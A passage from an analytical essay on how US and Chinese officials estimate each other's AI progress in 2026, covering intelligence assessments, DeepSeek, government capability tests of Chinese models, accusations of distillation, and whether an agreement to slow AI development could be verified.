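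The intelligence agencies can be more precise about intentions when they have more evidence. In 2026 they judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and had no fixed timetable for unification. This judgment about China's plans probably rests on more than public statements, since Beijing has never ruled out force. The passages on AI contain no comparable judgment.

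The 2026 assessment makes one claim about what drives the competition, which is that the leading position of the United States in AI "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems". This comes close to describing a security dilemma. The agencies do not apply that term to AI, but they use it elsewhere in the assessment when they warn that making American satellites safer will pose "a security dilemma" to competitors, who may respond with new weapons.

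In both years the agencies also thought that Beijing saw American policy as a coordinated effort to contain China and undermine the party's rule. If so, chip controls would naturally confirm Chinese leaders' fear. But in 2025 they also wrote that China wanted more "deference" from the United States, which is an ambition. The agencies therefore attribute both motives to China, and they do not say which matters more for AI.

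### What Chinese sources say about American AI

China publishes no equivalent of the American threat assessments, so outsiders rely on articles. State media tend to describe the gap between Chinese and American AI as small. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. Such a percentage depends heavily on the test. If one model answers 96 per cent of questions correctly and another 99 per cent, they differ by three points, but the second makes only a quarter as many mistakes. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap in late November was far wider than 3 per cent.

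Security officials such as Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, sound more worried. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), the analyst Paul Triolo said an American security firm had also caused concern in China by finding AI-related vulnerabilities in WeChat, the country's main messaging and payment app. If an American tool finds vulnerabilities in software that most Chinese people use, Beijing can learn that the tool works without spying.

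Chinese analysts have more difficulty assessing their rival's released models than American analysts do. They cannot download the best American models, and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access from China. But any Chinese company that gets around those restrictions to copy a model's abilities also learns how good the model is.

Chinese editors treat American assessments of China with suspicion. In September the Chinese site Huxiu published a translation of *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which put China 3 to 12 months behind the United States. The editors warned readers not to take the report as objective fact, saying that the security threats it described ultimately served to lobby the American government to suppress China. They may be right about the purpose, but the claim that China was catching up quickly would also have suited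 the editors.

### DeepSeek and a surprise that was not secret

Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission, said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

Part of the shock came from a figure of about $5.6 million that DeepSeek had given for training V3, the model on which it built R1. Many people took this to be the whole cost, but DeepSeek had said in its paper that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. R1 was a real achievement, but developing it from scratch cost more than $5.6 million. The company had used Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the American export limits of 2022. Washington banned its sale to China a year later.

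DeepSeek had also hidden very little. It showed a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and published V3 and the paper in December. An analyst who read Chinese technical papers could have seen most of what was coming. In their passage on AI in March 2025, two months after R1's release, the intelligence agencies noted the "rapid emergence" of many Chinese models but did not name DeepSeek.

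Americans drew opposite conclusions from DeepSeek's R1. David Sacks cited it to argue against Biden's AI rules, and Randall Schriver cited it to argue for tighter chip controls. Critics of the controls replied that a shortage of chips had only led Chinese engineers to use them better. Dario Amodei thought that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the general trend, and that chip controls therefore mattered more than ever.

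Chan's testimony reconciles some of these readings. He thinks the controls slowed Chinese laboratories by limiting their computing power, but also pushed them to make their models more efficient. That account fits the evidence. If it is right, R1's performance can't show whether the controls were a good idea, because nobody knows how good the model would have been without them.

Qian links Washington's worry about a secret Chinese advantage to a lingering "DeepSeek shock". The episode is a poor precedent for that fear, because DeepSeek published its R1 model and its methods, while a hidden programme would have to conceal both. R1 is better evidence that American officials can miss what a rival has published, a problem that a secret source in a laboratory would not solve.

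### How governments test Chinese models

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, on nine sets of problems in five fields: cyber operations, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each problem *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the problem is

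*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of problems that V4 Pro would solve half the time.

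To express this as a lag in time, CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months older. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. The estimates differ mainly because they were based on different problems. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent or more on every set of mathematics problems. But on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

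CAISI's estimate deserves more trust than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and because a developer cannot easily train a model on private problems. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which helps China's case.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip export rules, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests it may have a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows China falling further behind, while the article notes that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed roughly constant. Both measurements could be right, because CAISI and the index test models on different problems.

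The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, provides a partial check. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) used outside data to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) relies on AISI's own tests. AISI gave models 70 short hacking problems, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched an American model four months older on the short problems and one almost seven months older on the network attack. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

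AISI was comparing open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, though the leading open models it tested were Chinese. It thinks it slightly underestimated them because it did not try to get their best possible performance, and it warns against applying the result to other abilities. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also concluded that it was similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. The agreement on hacking makes it less likely that Washington's interests explain the American result.

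### A second surprise

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a comparison of how well they design web pages and similar software. Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, declared that China had caught up. It puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

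A week after the release, however, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at hacking. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers called the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited what they could run.

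Kimi K3 may well have been nearly level in one field and far behind in another. A government has to decide which field matters most, based on what it fears, before it can say how far behind its rival is. A trade official might choose building web pages, while an official who protects power stations would choose hacking.

The estimates from 2026 also differ in what they compare:

| Who | What the estimate compares | How far behind |
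|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | Leading open models with closed ones, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Fedasiuk, after Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 with the best American models | A couple of weeks |
| *Red Lines* | Chinese and American AI in general | 3 to 12 months |

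All of these are backward-looking. In June, GLM-5.2 matched what an American model could do in February, but two other American models had made unusually large advances in hacking in April. AISI says that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat those advances. A rival that is four months behind one model could still take two years to match the next.

The American government also knows more about American AI than about Chinese AI. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that an order Trump signed around the start of June lets American companies voluntarily share advanced models with the government before releasing them. Officials who see these models learn how far American laboratories are ahead of their own public products. They don't have this access to Chinese laboratories, so they can't know whether the American lead in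 unreleased models is larger or smaller than the lead in public ones.

### The dispute over extraction

American companies and officials accuse Chinese laboratories of secretly distilling American models on a huge scale. *Distillation* means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models.

Anthropic published the most detailed figures, including the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to three Chinese companies. According to Chan, OpenAI and Google have documented similar campaigns, which spread their requests over many accounts to hide where they came from. American companies have since begun to share information about these campaigns. The US government has called them "aggressive, malicious", the Associated Press reports, and China replied that Washington wanted to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly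 of the AI industry", without addressing the evidence about the accounts.

Account records can show that somebody asked an American model millions of questions in a suspicious pattern. They are weaker evidence of who was behind the accounts, since outsiders have to trust a company that competes with the accused. They cannot show how much the answers improved the Chinese models, because that would require comparing a Chinese model with a version trained without those answers, which only the Chinese laboratory could make.

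In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Chan had told another House committee in April that the extraction campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise the original work in Chinese papers. The two positions overlap, because "much" could mean a third or nine-tenths. The joint report has a classified annex, so the committee may have stronger evidence than it can publish.

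If Chinese progress comes mainly from extraction, Chinese models should fall behind over the next year as American companies block it. Tom's Hardware lists the crackdown on distillation among the reasons for expecting a nine-month lag. But Washington also cut off access to rented chips in November, and a wider gap could come from either measure.

The more of China's progress extraction explains, the less reason there is to fear a sudden Chinese lead, because a laboratory that depends on copying a model has trouble passing it. The committee worries instead that the world will come to depend on China. It describes Chinese open models as a deliberate strategy to create that dependence, and compares them to the cheap equipment from Huawei and ZTE that American telephone companies bought and later had to remove at public expense. Copied models could create that kind of dependence, but their spread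 does not prove that the strategy exists, because a company that simply wanted customers would also offer a cheap product.

### Why a good estimate does not settle intentions

Even an agency that knew for certain that China was eight months behind would still have trouble inferring China's motives, because a government that wanted only safety and one that wanted to dominate would both probably build the best models their chips allowed.

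Analysts can learn more from how a government uses its models, though not always enough to establish its motives. The joint report has an annex on Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force. Evidence of a close connection between them would show that the army wants good hacking tools, but not whether it is preparing to attack or expects to be attacked. The Pentagon also buys from American AI companies.

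Many officials who cannot judge a rival's intentions plan for the worst that its capabilities would allow, as McNamara said he had done with Soviet missiles. With AI, they often assume the worst about capabilities too. In his September essay, which Qian quotes, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

Under that rule, the length of a safe slowdown depends on which estimate officials believe. An official who accepts CAISI's May figure has about eight months to spare, while one who wants to be safe under every published estimate has a couple of weeks. More research cannot give the cautious official more time, because a new estimate can lower the smallest published figure but never raise it. To justify a longer slowdown, he would have to reject the low estimates as mistaken, and he would be blamed if he were wrong.

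A small lead and a large one can also support the same policy. Sacks told Fox Business in June that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", that "every month counts", and that strict regulation could lose the race. Three months later, Trump put the lead at a year or more and still refused to slow down. People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate of China's ability. When Sacks used a CAISI report to argue again for light regulation, the AI researcher Gary Marcus accepted the report in *An open letter to David Sacks* but thought the United States should consider working with China instead.

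Leaders may not give such estimates much weight anyway. Yarhi-Milo found that they rely on vivid impressions, and a Chinese model at the top of a public ranking probably leaves a more vivid impression than a table of estimates with error bars.

### Could anyone verify a Chinese promise?

In September 2026 Sacks argued on Fox News against a slowdown agreed with China. He said the United States could check what the Soviet Union did during the Cold War, but with AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Whether he is right depends on what the two countries promise to do.

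Nobody could verify a promise to stop looking for better algorithms, because a few researchers can do that work on ordinary computers. A promise not to train very large models is easier to check, because training them requires many advanced chips in one place or closely connected. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep records of each training run. An inspector could then check that the training described in the records produced the snapshots. Governments would also have to track chip sales to prevent secret stockpiling.

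Tracking chips is the weak point. By Chan's figures, Huawei and Cambricon planned to make 1.25 million AI chips between them in 2026. If a forbidden project needed 100,000 chips, losing track of 5 per cent of that output, or 62,500 chips, would not be enough to supply it, but losing 10 per cent, or 125,000, would. Better training methods would shrink this margin. If the project needed only 50,000 chips, even a 5 per cent loss would be enough. No two rival governments have tried Shavit's method, and it would require them to let each other influence the design of their chips.

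Sacks is right that the United States could not verify a Chinese slowdown today, but his claim is weaker if he means that it never could. American analysts could not count Soviet missiles reliably in 1960 either, and the superpowers began to limit them only after satellites had made counting possible.

Imperfect verification can also work if it reveals cheating early enough for the other side to respond. A country that is eight months ahead can find out later than one that is two weeks ahead and still respond in time. A large American lead would therefore make an imperfectly verified agreement safer for the United States, but it would not reassure China, which would start from behind and would suffer more from American cheating.

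Sacks had been more open to talks in May. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, he thought discussions with China were worthwhile, though limited, and cited the unverifiable agreement between Biden and Xi about AI and nuclear weapons as a success. He could consistently believe that a slowdown needs inspectors but a promise that requires little sacrifice doesn't. But in June he also said there was "very little evidence" for an imminent AI catastrophe. If he still believes that, he would probably oppose a slowdown even with perfect inspection, and the difficulty of verification would be a justification for his position but not a motive.

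Demands for proof also come from China. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked equally well on its own companies. China would have at least as much trouble checking this as Americans would have checking a Chinese promise, because the leading American models are closed and privately owned.
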